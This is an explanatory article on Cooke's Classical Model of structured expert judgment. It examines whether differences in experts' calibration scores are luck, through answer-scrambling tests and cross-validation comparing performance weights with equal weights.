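# The random expert hypothesis: are differences in expert calibration luck?

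## What does it mean to weight experts by their measured accuracy?

Structured expert judgment is a group of methods for turning experts' opinions into probabilities. Governments and companies use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the sea-level rise from melting ice sheets or the cost of an invasive fish. The best-known method that tests the experts before relying on them is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Each expert answers some questions to which the analyst has, or will soon have, the answers. Experts who describe their own uncertainty well on those questions get more weight in the final result. The random expert hypothesis is the claim that the differences these tests find between experts are due to luck.

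### Pooling several opinions

Analysts consult several experts for much the same reason that experimenters take several measurements: Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, liken a bigger panel to a bigger sample. The analyst then has to make one distribution out of many. The usual tool is the linear opinion pool, a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions:

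f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + … + wₙfₙ(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, fᵢ is expert i's distribution for it, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. With equal weights, each of the n experts gets wᵢ = 1/n. Suppose one volcanologist puts the chance of an eruption this year at 10% and another puts it at 50%. Equal weights give 30%, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 14%.

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. Averaging their percentiles instead can give badly wrong results, even though the two methods look similar. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) imagine two experts who are each 90% sure of their range, one giving 0 to 1 and the other 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. The linear pool puts roughly half the probability around each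 expert's range.

### Statistical accuracy

The Classical Model chooses the weights using seed questions, which come from the experts' field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon know. In a study of foodborne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef from 2016 tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. The question tests whether experts can put a sensible range around a figure they aren't expected to know. The target questions, which the panel was convened to answer, require the same skill. The subject of the seed questions also matters. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, point to studies in which performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance in an expert's own field.

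For each question the expert names three numbers: a 5th percentile, which the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a 50th percentile (the median) and a 95th percentile. (Some studies add the 25th and 75th.) The three numbers cut the possible answers into four bins, and the expert's own statement fixes the probability of each bin:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Once the true answers are in, the analyst counts how many fell into each bin and divides by the number of questions N. That gives a second set of four shares, s. If the expert's percentiles mean what they should, s will be close to p. The relative entropy measures the gap between them:

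I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I(s, p) is zero when s equals p and grows as the two diverge. If true answers land in the bins independently with probabilities p, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom for large N (the four shares must add up to one, so only three are free to vary). The expert's statistical accuracy, which older papers call the calibration score, is the p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have an I(s, p) at least this large.

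A high p-value is a good score for an expert, and a value near zero is a bad one. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, stresses that the analyst uses the language of hypothesis testing to grade experts, without formally rejecting any of them.

Two experts each answer ten seed questions. For Expert A, one true answer falls below the 5th percentile, four between the 5th percentile and the median, four between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 to the relative entropy, and each inner bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The total is 0.044, the statistic is 0.89, and the p-value is 0.83. This is the best possible score with ten questions, because a perfect match would require 0.5 answers in each outer bin and 4.5 in each inner bin. A score of 1 requires at least twenty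 questions.

For Expert B, the counts of true answers are (3, 2, 2, 3). The expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer four times out of ten, when they should have contained it about nine times. The relative entropy is 0.751, the statistic is 15.0 and the p-value is about 0.0018.

Ten questions make a coarse test. A perfectly calibrated expert would have an average of half a true answer in each outer bin, and the chi-square approximation is poor with numbers that small. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) take an expert with A's score of 0.83 and change only four medians, so that each exactly matches the true answer. Because a true answer equal to the median counts in the bin below it, the pattern becomes (1, 6, 2, 1), and the score drops to 0.39 even though the medians are more accurate. Hanea and Nane advise against reading anything into a difference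 like this, and treat scores below 0.05, such as B's, as the ones that signal a real problem.

### Information and weights

An expert could be statistically accurate and nearly useless, by giving very wide ranges. The second measure, the information score, rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst takes the interval that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at both ends. A uniform distribution over that interval stands for knowing nothing. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale.) If rₖ is the share of the interval inside the expert's bin k, the score for the question is

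Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

and the expert's information score is the average over the seed questions. Hanea and Nane work this out for a percentage, with 0 to 100 as the interval. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, so halving the range about doubles the score. The catch is that anybody can do this. Three numbers close together earn a high information score wherever the truth lies.

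For that reason the Classical Model multiplies the two. The combined score is statistical accuracy times the information score, and an expert's performance weight is his or her share of the panel's total. If B's ranges are narrow enough to earn twice A's information score, the result is this:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| 2N·I(s, p) | 0.89 | 15.0 |
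| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score (assumed) | 1 | 2 |
| Combined score | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Performance weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Equal weight | 50% | 50% |

B would need about 460 times A's information score to receive the same weight, but Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude. The weights therefore depend mainly on accuracy, and information separates experts whose accuracy is similar.

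Analysts usually also set a cutoff on statistical accuracy and give zero weight to any expert below it. In theory, the cutoff ensures that experts maximize their long-run weight by stating their honest beliefs, but the theory doesn't determine what the cutoff should be. Some analysts use 5% or 1%, which would give B zero weight. Others set it low enough to keep everyone. A third option is to try each possible cutoff, score the resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff that gives the pool the highest combined score. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert got all the weight.

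One of their panels closely resembles A and B. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts gave ranges for office rents in large Dutch cities and answered 16 seed questions. One risk analyst had the highest information score of the five (1.54) but the lowest statistical accuracy (0.00006). A portfolio manager with an information score of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.33 received all the weight.

### How uneven real experts are

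Those 45 panels were the first edition of the TU Delft database, which holds the experts' answers from studies that used the Classical Model for a paying client. That edition covered 521 experts and 67,001 elicited distributions, on subjects from nuclear accidents to option trading. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* added 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. The post-2006 part had grown to 49 studies by 2020, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and to 58 by 2022. Most research on the random expert hypothesis uses this newer part, whose studies were better funded and more uniform in design.

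Most of the 530 experts did badly. If all were perfectly calibrated, a test at the 5% level would reject about one in twenty, but Cooke and colleagues found that it would reject about three quarters. The main fault seems to be overconfidence. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, plotted where the truth fell in 6,761 of these forecasts. The true values pile up at the very lowest and highest percentiles, as they would if the experts' ranges were too narrow.

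The best and worst statistical accuracy scores in a panel generally differ by four or more orders of magnitude, according to *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). In the panel-by-panel scores listed by Marti and colleagues, the best of nine experts on nitrogen removal in Chesapeake Bay scored 0.71 and the worst 0.00000000000003. The range was narrower among five experts on airport safety, from 0.71 to 0.0008. In a panel of five on antimicrobial resistance in Spain, even the best expert scored only 0.00002. When all the scores are this low, there is little measured accuracy on which to base performance weights, and Hanea and Nane think equal weights are then a much better choice than giving all the weight to the least bad expert.

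The score falls very steeply as an expert's ranges miss the true value more often, so a difference of four orders of magnitude does not necessarily mean an enormous difference in skill. With ten questions, the pattern (1, 4, 4, 1) scores 0.83, (2, 3, 3, 2) scores 0.10, (3, 2, 2, 3) scores 0.0018 and (4, 1, 1, 4) scores 0.000005. The first and last scores differ by a factor of more than 100,000 only because one expert's ranges contained the true value eight times and the other's twice.

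Luck can produce some of the differences in experts' measured accuracy. Suppose ten equally skilled, overconfident experts each give ten 90% ranges, and each range has only a 50% chance of containing the true value. If their hits and misses are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one expert gets eight or more right, and the same chance that at least one gets two or fewer. An analyst who saw only the scores would mistake these differences for differences in skill.

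### The hypothesis

In 2008, Cooke and Goossens asked whether differences in calibration were due to chance, and conceded that a lack of persistence would "cast a long shadow" over performance weights. Marti and colleagues later turned this question into a testable claim, the random expert hypothesis, which is that "apparent differences in expert performance are due to random stressors affecting the elicitation".

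They name several kinds of luck. An expert may have a good day, or may have trouble at home or at work. An expert may also happen to know more about one seed question, perhaps from having just read the relevant report. In the 2020 article, Cooke and colleagues add distraction, fatigue and the analyst's choice of seed questions.

Experts on a panel tend to be wrong about the same things. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Nane and Cooke recorded the percentile at which each true value fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variance in those percentiles, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. These figures support the luck hypothesis less than they appear to, because the calculation compares the experts' average percentiles, and an overconfident expert who misses equally often on both sides has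 the same average as a perfectly calibrated one. They do show how much the results depend on which questions the analyst picks.

The choice between equal and performance weights depends on whether the differences in experts' accuracy last. Experts are scored on seed questions, but the client cares about target questions, whose answers usually aren't known until long after the decision. If A beat B on the seed questions by luck, there is no reason to trust A more on the target questions, and a weight of 99.6% is unjustified. Equal weights would then be reasonable, and the analyst could skip the considerable work of finding seed questions. But if A is lastingly better than B at judging uncertainty, equal weighting gives half the weight to B, whose ranges are usually wrong.

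Marti and colleagues argue that anyone who uses equal weights is assuming the random expert hypothesis, knowingly or not, though some defenders of equal weights would dispute this. They say nobody had tested that assumption directly before they shuffled the answers of real panels to see what luck alone would produce.

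## How was the luck hypothesis tested, and what did the data show?

Marti and colleagues tested the hypothesis by randomly reassigning each panel's answers among its experts. If only luck separates the experts, the reshuffled panel should have scores much like those of the real one. If some experts are consistently better than others, shuffling will mix their answers with those of weaker colleagues, and the differences between experts' scores will shrink.

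### Shuffling the answers

For each seed question, the shuffle pools all the experts' answers (each a full set of percentiles), and each artificial expert draws one without replacement. In an example from Harkema (2022), *Is every expert equal?*, three experts answer the first question with (3, 6, 9), (4, 7.5, 9) and (2, 5, 8). After the shuffle, the first artificial expert has the second expert's answers to questions one and two and the third expert's answer to question three.

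The result is a scrambled panel with as many experts as the real one and every original answer used exactly once. Answers never move between questions, so a question that surprised everybody stays hard for the artificial experts. Marti and colleagues drew 1,000 shuffles for each study because there are far too many possible shuffles to try them all.

Take Experts A and B again. An even mix of their answers gives both artificial experts the pattern (2, 3, 3, 2).

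| | Real panel | Evenly mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | (1, 4, 4, 1) and (3, 2, 2, 3) | (2, 3, 3, 2) twice |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 and 0.0018 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.0018 | 0.10 |

The real panel has the higher average, spread and maximum, and the lower minimum. These are the four statistics in the test.

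The original and artificial panels contain the same 20 answers, and in both the truth falls outside the 90% range eight times. Marti and colleagues write that the original experts "perform better", but their higher average does not reflect fewer misses. The average changes because the score falls steeply and unevenly as an expert's misses increase. Moving two misses from B to A lowers A's score by 0.73 and raises B's by only 0.10. When a real panel has a higher average than its scrambled versions, some of its experts generally made far more than their share of the mistakes.

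A single panel this small proves little, so the test only becomes powerful when it covers many panels. If A and B never missed on the same question, the shuffle assigns each of the eight misses to A or B with equal probability, and 29% of shuffles will be at least as lopsided as the real split of six to two.

Shuffling also breaks any link among one expert's answers. Skill creates such a link, but so does a bad day that spoils every answer in a session, which Marti and colleagues count as luck. The test can't separate skill from bad days, which limits what the result implies for weighting experts.

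### The first 44 studies

For each of 44 studies from the newer part of the TU Delft database, Marti and colleagues recorded the share of scrambled panels that the real panel beat on each statistic. (For the minimum, the lower score wins.) They used only statistical accuracy and left the information score for later. If differences between experts were luck, the real panel would beat more than half of its scrambled versions in about 22 of the 44 studies. A binomial test gives the probability that luck alone would produce a count at least as high as the one observed.

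Experts in 17 of these studies gave five percentiles instead of three. Marti and colleagues reduced the five percentiles to three for the main test, then analyzed these 17 studies again separately with all five.

| Statistic | All 44 studies: real panel ahead | p-value | 17 five-percentile studies: real panel ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 37 | 2.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation | 34 | 1.94 × 10⁻⁴ | 13 | 0.025 |
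| Maximum | 33 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.31 |
| Minimum | 36 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.001 |

The Chesapeake Bay nitrogen study, with nine experts and 11 seed questions, is one of the clearest cases against the luck hypothesis. Its experts were more accurate on average than those in 99.7% of the 1,000 scrambled panels, and their accuracy varied more than in 96.4% of them. The best real expert beat the best artificial expert in 95.4% of the panels, and no panel had an expert as bad as the worst real one.

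Some panels showed the opposite pattern. In a study of surgery for obstetric fistula, the real panel had a higher average than only 11.6% of its scrambled versions and a larger spread than only 14.9%, so its eight experts were, if anything, more alike than luck would have made them. But such panels were rare. In 16 of the 44 studies, the real panel's average was higher than that of at least 95% of the scrambled panels, when luck would produce about two such studies. Three rows of the published results seem to contain copying errors, but correcting them could change each count by three at most, so the results would still count against the hypothesis.

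The evidence from the 17 five-percentile studies is much weaker. The real panels' lead was clear on the minimum, narrowly significant on the spread, and not significant on the average or the maximum. (Marti and colleagues print 0.024 for the average and 0.167 for the spread, but the counts in their table give the reverse. They also print 0.17 for the maximum, where the count gives 0.31.) The sample is small, and each study had only 8 to 11 seed questions. The five-percentile format probably doesn't explain the weaker evidence, since Marti and colleagues found no detectable difference when they scored the same studies both ways.

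### Forty-nine studies and eight statistics

Cooke and colleagues repeated the test with five more studies, including the 2018 ice sheet panel and one on political violence. They dropped experts who had skipped a seed question, which left 526. They also calculated the four statistics for the combined score.

The binomial test only counts how often the real panel is above the median, so a panel that beats 51% of its scrambled versions counts the same as one that beats 99%. Cooke and colleagues therefore added a sum test, which adds up the fraction of scrambled panels that the real panel beats in each of the 49 studies. If differences are luck, each fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the sum should be close to 24.5, with a standard deviation of √(49/12) = 2.02. For average accuracy the sum was 38.36, almost seven standard deviations above the expected value.

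The counts below follow from the binomial p-values that Cooke and colleagues report.

| Statistic | Accuracy: studies above median | Accuracy: sum test p-value | Combined score: studies above median | Combined score: sum test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 42 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 41 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Standard deviation | 40 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 41 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Maximum | 37 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 39 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
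| Minimum | 40 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 40 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹² |

In 20 of the 49 studies, average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels, compared with the 2.45 studies expected from luck. Cooke also reports in the magazine Resources that the most accurate real expert beat 70% of the best artificial experts in 31 studies, compared with about 15 expected from luck.

These eight results are weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations would be, because they come from the same panels, and 44 of the 49 studies were in the first test. Both tests also treat the studies as independent, although six of the panels come from one evaluation of child health insurance grants and four from one project on antimicrobial resistance. Correcting for this dependence would raise the p-values somewhat, but they are so small that the conclusion would almost certainly hold.

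Studies with more seed questions tended to show a larger gap between real and scrambled panels. The rank correlation was 0.40 for average accuracy (anything above 0.24 is significant with 49 studies). The number of experts mattered much less. The link with seed questions is further evidence against the luck hypothesis, because more questions make real differences between experts easier to see. If the differences were luck, extra questions would not widen the gap, since a scrambled panel answers as many questions as the real one.

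Extra questions add less information when they are related. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the accuracy score assumes independent questions, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One surprise can then push many true answers into the same bin and give a well-calibrated expert a bad score. In Calleo's simulations, 14% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with ten strongly related questions, and 68% did with a hundred. Calleo also estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

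A surprise that affects all experts equally can't explain the scrambling results, because it affects the artificial experts too. But an expert with a firm view about oil prices will tend to get the oil questions all right or all wrong, and shuffling breaks up that pattern. In panels with related seed questions, one lucky guess could therefore look like consistent skill. Calleo did not rerun the scrambling test, so the size of this effect is unknown.

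### In how many panels is it all luck?

Cooke and colleagues reject the hypothesis for the whole collection but accept that it may be true for panels whose experts are all equally good or equally bad. They estimate that this applies to about a fifth of the studies. To get this figure, they subtract each study's fraction for average accuracy from one, which gives that study's p-value, and add up the p-values. They interpret the total, 49 − 38.36 = 10.64, as the number of false rejections to expect if one rejected the hypothesis in all 49 studies.

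This is a mistake, because a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. In panels where the differences are luck, p-values average 0.5, so ten such panels would add only about 5 to the total. A total of 10.64 could come from about 21 luck-only panels if the other 28 all had p-values near zero. It could also come from no luck-only panels, if the differences are real everywhere but often too small to detect with ten or so seed questions.

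The number of panels below the median gives a better estimate. A luck-only panel is equally likely to fall on either side of the median, and only seven of the 49 fell below it on average accuracy. Doubling that number suggests about 14 luck-only panels, or 29%. This estimate is probably too high, because some panels with real differences will also have fallen below the median by chance. One fifth is therefore plausible, although the calculation behind it is invalid. The test alone could not rule out luck in 29 of the 49 panels, because they did not reach the 95th percentile.

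### Differences between fields

Harkema repeated the test in a bachelor's thesis at Delft, which Cooke co-supervised, using separately written code and 50 studies, six of which were not in the first test. The only statistic Harkema tested, the combined score of the best expert, was above the scrambled median in 38 of the 50 studies (p = 0.00015), and the sum test gave p = 0.000004. The agreement is a useful check on the earlier calculations, but most of the data are the same.

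Harkema then split the studies by field:

| Field | Studies | Best expert above scrambled median | Binomial p-value | Sum test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 21 | 18 | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |
| Health | 15 | 11 | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| Policy | 14 | 9 | 0.21 | 0.069 |

Harkema used a two-sided test, which requires a p-value below 0.025 in this table, and rejected the hypothesis for science but not for health or policy. Cooke and colleagues used a one-sided test, and by their standard the sum test would also reject the hypothesis for health.

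The three counts (18 of 21, 11 of 15 and 9 of 14) do not show that experts differ in science but are interchangeable in other fields. A chi-square test gives p = 0.33, so gaps this large between fields would arise by chance about a third of the time. The science panels also had more seed questions, with a median of 13 against 10 in each of the other fields, and that alone would make differences between their experts easier to detect. Harkema suggests that the health and policy samples may have been too small.

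### How much comes from the worst experts

In the 49 studies, the luck hypothesis explained the very low scores less well than the very high ones. The sum test's p-value is about 100,000 times smaller for the minimum accuracy than for the maximum. Harkema also found that the worse a panel's worst expert was, the further its best expert tended to rank above the best artificial experts (rank correlation −0.50). That ranking correlated less strongly with the number of seed questions (0.35).

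A bad expert makes the best one look better because the shuffle spreads the bad expert's answers among the artificial experts. If a panel has four equally good experts, a fifth whose ranges never contain the truth, and ten seed questions, each artificial expert receives on average two of the fifth expert's answers. Most artificial experts then score worse than the four good experts did. The real panel will tend to beat its scrambled versions, and the luck hypothesis will rightly fail, even though the four good experts do not differ in skill. Harkema concludes that the scoring may do more to limit the influence of the worst expert than to increase that of the best.

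The correlation is suggestive, but part of it may come from the number of seed questions. With more questions, an overconfident expert's score falls closer to zero and real differences between experts become easier to detect, so low scores and detected differences would tend to occur together even if the worst expert had no special role. As a more direct check, Harkema proposes removing the low scorers and running the test again. If the remaining experts still differed by more than chance would explain, there would be a case for ranking the good experts as well as excluding the bad ones.

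More recent data suggest that experts differ consistently in whether they give ranges wide enough to allow for their errors. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analyzed 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten seed questions each, 698 experts in all. Differences between questions explained 40% of the variance in where the truth fell within each expert's distribution, and differences between experts only 8%, much as in the ice sheet study. Experts on a panel tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. But when Cooke looked only at whether each 90% range contained the truth, differences between experts explained more of the variance than differences between questions.

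## Does the result show that performance weights beat equal weights?

Rejecting the luck hypothesis does not by itself show that performance weights give better forecasts than equal weights. The analyst must also be able to identify the better experts from about ten answers each, and giving those experts more weight must improve the combined forecast. Cross-validation tests this directly by setting the weights on some seed questions and trying them on the rest. The results favor performance weights, but mainly because performance-weighted pools give narrower ranges.

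### From different experts to better forecasts

Shuffling changes who gave each answer but not the answers themselves, so the equal-weight pool stays the same. Marti and colleagues conclude that equal weighting implies the random expert hypothesis, and that anyone who rejects the hypothesis must reject equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues claim more narrowly that the hypothesis follows from the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights.

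Even the narrower claim doesn't follow. Shuffling would leave the equal-weight pool unchanged if one expert were always right and all the others always wrong, so the pool's stability is no evidence that experts are alike. The argument needs the further premise that weights based on experts' seed answers will beat equal weights whenever experts differ, which is what the two sides dispute.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that Bolger and Rowe, two critics of performance weighting, argued in 2015 that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. Cooke and colleagues attribute a similar worry to Winkler and colleagues. Someone who holds this view can accept that some experts are better than others and still use equal weights.

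Ten questions leave a lot of room for error. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher accuracy score 14% of the time with ten questions and 24% of the time with five. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, the score cannot reliably distinguish that expert from a perfectly calibrated one, even with 50 questions. The scores are better at identifying very poor experts than at ranking good ones.

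This noise also affects the weights. For the 2018 ice sheet panel, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 out of 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out.

### Bad days and lasting skill

The scrambling test cannot distinguish an expert who was tired all day from one who always performs poorly. This matters less for weighting if experts answer the seed and target questions in one sitting, because fatigue will affect both. A tired expert should then get less weight, even if they would do well next week. A bad day makes the weights misleading if it affects only the seed questions, or if an analyst reuses old scores in a new study.

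Generalizing from seed questions to target questions is more worrying, because the two can be different kinds of question. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the commercial fish catch in 2006, which official reports later supplied. The 41 target questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and about what they would have been if ships had never brought invasive species to the lakes.

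The analysts gave all the weight to two of the nine experts. The pool of those two scored 0.93 for statistical accuracy on the seed questions, against 0.044 for equal weights, but the analysts had used those same questions to set the weights. Nobody can observe what the fish catch would have been without the invaders, so there is no way to check whether the two experts were also better at that kind of question.

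Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on whether skill lasts. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started a four-year tournament in 2011 on political, economic and military events. Hanea and colleagues analyzed data from one team, covering 150 participants and 155 questions. From the third year, the team grouped the previous year's best forecasters together without telling them why. This group did better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hanea and colleagues say that the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament and had many more forecasters, also found that past performance predicted later performance.

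The tournament evidence supports weighting forecasters by their record on similar questions, but it is less relevant to the Classical Model. Participants gave probabilities for yes-or-no events, and the team chose the best of them by Brier score, the squared error of those probabilities, which depends on knowledge as well as calibration. Effort may also have mattered, because participants who contributed more to the online discussions had better scores. This evidence doesn't show that the ability to give a sensible 90% range lasts from year to year. Hanea and colleagues tried Classical Model weights within one top group and found a slight improvement that was not significant, but they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

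### Testing the weights on other questions

Clemen published the best-known negative result in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, weighted the experts by their answers to the others, and used the resulting pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in five. Marti and colleagues object that Clemen did not choose the 14 studies at random or justify the choice.

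Cooke also argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it shifts weight toward the experts who did worst on the omitted question. In his example, one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads, another gives it 0.2, and each is weighted by how well they predicted the tosses. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. Leaving out one tail raises the first expert's weight to 0.8, so the pool gives heads 0.68 and the omitted tail only 0.32. The same happens in reverse when a head is left out. Over the ten tosses, the weighted pool's likelihood is about 87 times lower than that of equal weights, although the two pools are identical on the full data.

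The coin example doesn't prove that Clemen's method is biased, because it assumes an even split between heads and tails. If a fair coin lands heads seven times out of ten, the same procedure makes the weighted pool look better than equal weights, even though no forecast can beat 0.5. Averaged over all possible runs, these errors in the log-likelihood cancel. Clemen's method may still be biased, because statistical accuracy, unlike the log-likelihood, isn't a sum of scores for individual questions.

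Cooke also shows that in a study with 23 seed questions, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which single question was left out. He treats this as a flaw in Clemen's test, but it is at least as much a reason to doubt the weights.

Later researchers held back more questions at a time. In 2008, Cooke split the seed questions in each of 13 studies in half and tested the weights set on each half against the other half. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split in 62 studies, some of which were parts of larger ones. Colson and Cooke applied the same computer code to 33 newer studies in 2017, and Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. For a study with ten seed questions, they set the weights on eight and tested them on the other two, then averaged the results over all 45 ways to do this.

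| Analysis | Questions held back | Performance weights ahead | Probability if neither is better | Average ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 | 0.21 | not given |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 | 0.005 | not given |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 | 0.0002 | 2.46 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 | 0.0000002 | 1.63 |

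The advantage depends heavily on having at least one good expert. In the 49 studies, the average ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and only 1.2 when it was lower. Colson and Cooke found that about a fifth of the 33 newer panels had no expert with a score above 0.05.

In the scrambling test, the eight experts on the obstetric fistula panel looked more alike than luck would have made them, and all of them scored poorly. When Cooke set weights using one or two seed questions and scored the experts' combined judgments on all ten, performance weights beat equal weights in only 21 of 55 trials. In a study of Asian carp in Lake Erie, they did better in 116 of 120.

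### Narrower ranges, lower accuracy

In the 49 studies, performance weights beat equal weights only on informativeness. Their average statistical accuracy on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, so the ratio of 1.63 in combined scores implies that the performance-weighted pools were roughly twice as informative. Cooke and colleagues equate this with 90% ranges about half as wide.

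The average scores of 0.54 and 0.43 are what one would expect on a two-question test from pools whose 90% ranges contain the truth about 88% and 74% of the time. The drop from 88% to 74% looks like a real loss of accuracy, although Cooke and colleagues write that the Classical Model gains information "without sacrificing statistical accuracy".

Marti and colleagues had suggested that their scrambling results meant performance weights would beat equal weights on accuracy too, but left the question to future research. The cross-validation results suggest the opposite. The scrambling test compares individual experts, but a pool can be well calibrated even if most of its members are overconfident, because their narrow ranges lie in different places and the average of their distributions covers all of them. Performance weights often remove this protection by relying on one or two experts.

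Whether half the width is worth the extra misses depends on the decision. The combined score is also a questionable measure when the test is short. Cooke calculated the average accuracy scores of three kinds of forecaster on five and ten questions. The first row below shows the same calculation for two questions.

| Test questions | 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time | 80% of the time | 60% of the time |
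|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

If a perfectly calibrated pool has an information score of 1 and a severely overconfident pool has a score of 2, the overconfident pool gets the higher combined score with two test questions (0.66 against 0.56) but the lower one with ten (0.26 against 0.44). In 2013 Cooke recommended keeping at least eight questions for the test. The later analysis of 49 studies mostly used two or three, because holding out more would leave too few training questions to produce stable weights.

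But short tests can't explain the whole advantage, because in the data from Eggstaff and colleagues, the ratio in favor of performance weights was larger when the test was longer. Another possible explanation is that a pool of one or two experts tends to be narrower than a pool of ten, whoever the experts are. Comparing the weighted pools with equally small pools of randomly chosen experts would show how much of the advantage comes from selecting better experts rather than from using fewer of them. The random pools would probably do worse, because most experts are overconfident.

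### Single best guesses

Cooke and colleagues also report that performance weights improve point predictions over a baseline, the plain average of the experts' medians. For the question about Salmonella in ground beef, the true number was 200. The baseline was 533, while the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weighted pools were both close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the baseline's errors were on average 1.65 times as large as those of performance weights and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight pool.

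An error ratio of 1.65 means that the error fell by 39%, and a ratio of 1.46 means that it fell by 32%, not by the 65% and 46% that Cooke and colleagues report. Performance weights therefore had errors about 12% smaller than the equal-weight pool. Even this figure is probably too favorable, because the weights seem to have been tested on the same questions used to set them. Cooke and colleagues describe no split between training and test questions for this analysis.

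The equal-weight figure does not have this problem, because equal weights require no training. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for full distributions and pooling them, which doesn't require scoring the experts. Some evidence suggests that performance weights bring a further gain on new questions. Cooke mentions that Eggstaff and colleagues found performance-weighted medians closer to the truth in cross-validation as well.

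### What the critics want

Bolger and Rowe want tests on the target questions, and Hanea and colleagues share their concern. Cross-validation shows only that performance on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions. Cooke notes that the answers to the target questions later became known in a few studies, but in most they don't arrive in time to matter for the decision. Bolger and Rowe recommend facilitated discussion among the experts as an alternative to the Classical Model. Hanea and colleagues accept discussion but want each expert to give a private final estimate afterwards, which an analyst can still weight by performance.

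Some researchers who question whether an expert's performance persists do not defend equal weights. Cooke and colleagues report that Wilson (2017) and Wilson and Farrow (2018) raised the concern that performance may not last, but that the same researchers found equal weights performed worse in the older studies.

### When seed questions are related

The accuracy score assumes that seed questions are independent. Calleo showed that this assumption can give well-calibrated experts very low scores, and it also affects the weights. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, had defended independence as something the client wants, rather than an assumption about the expert. An expert whose ranges keep missing the true values shouldn't need to see the answers before widening them. But Calleo's problem arises even for an ideal expert, who can score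 poorly because of which questions the analyst chose.

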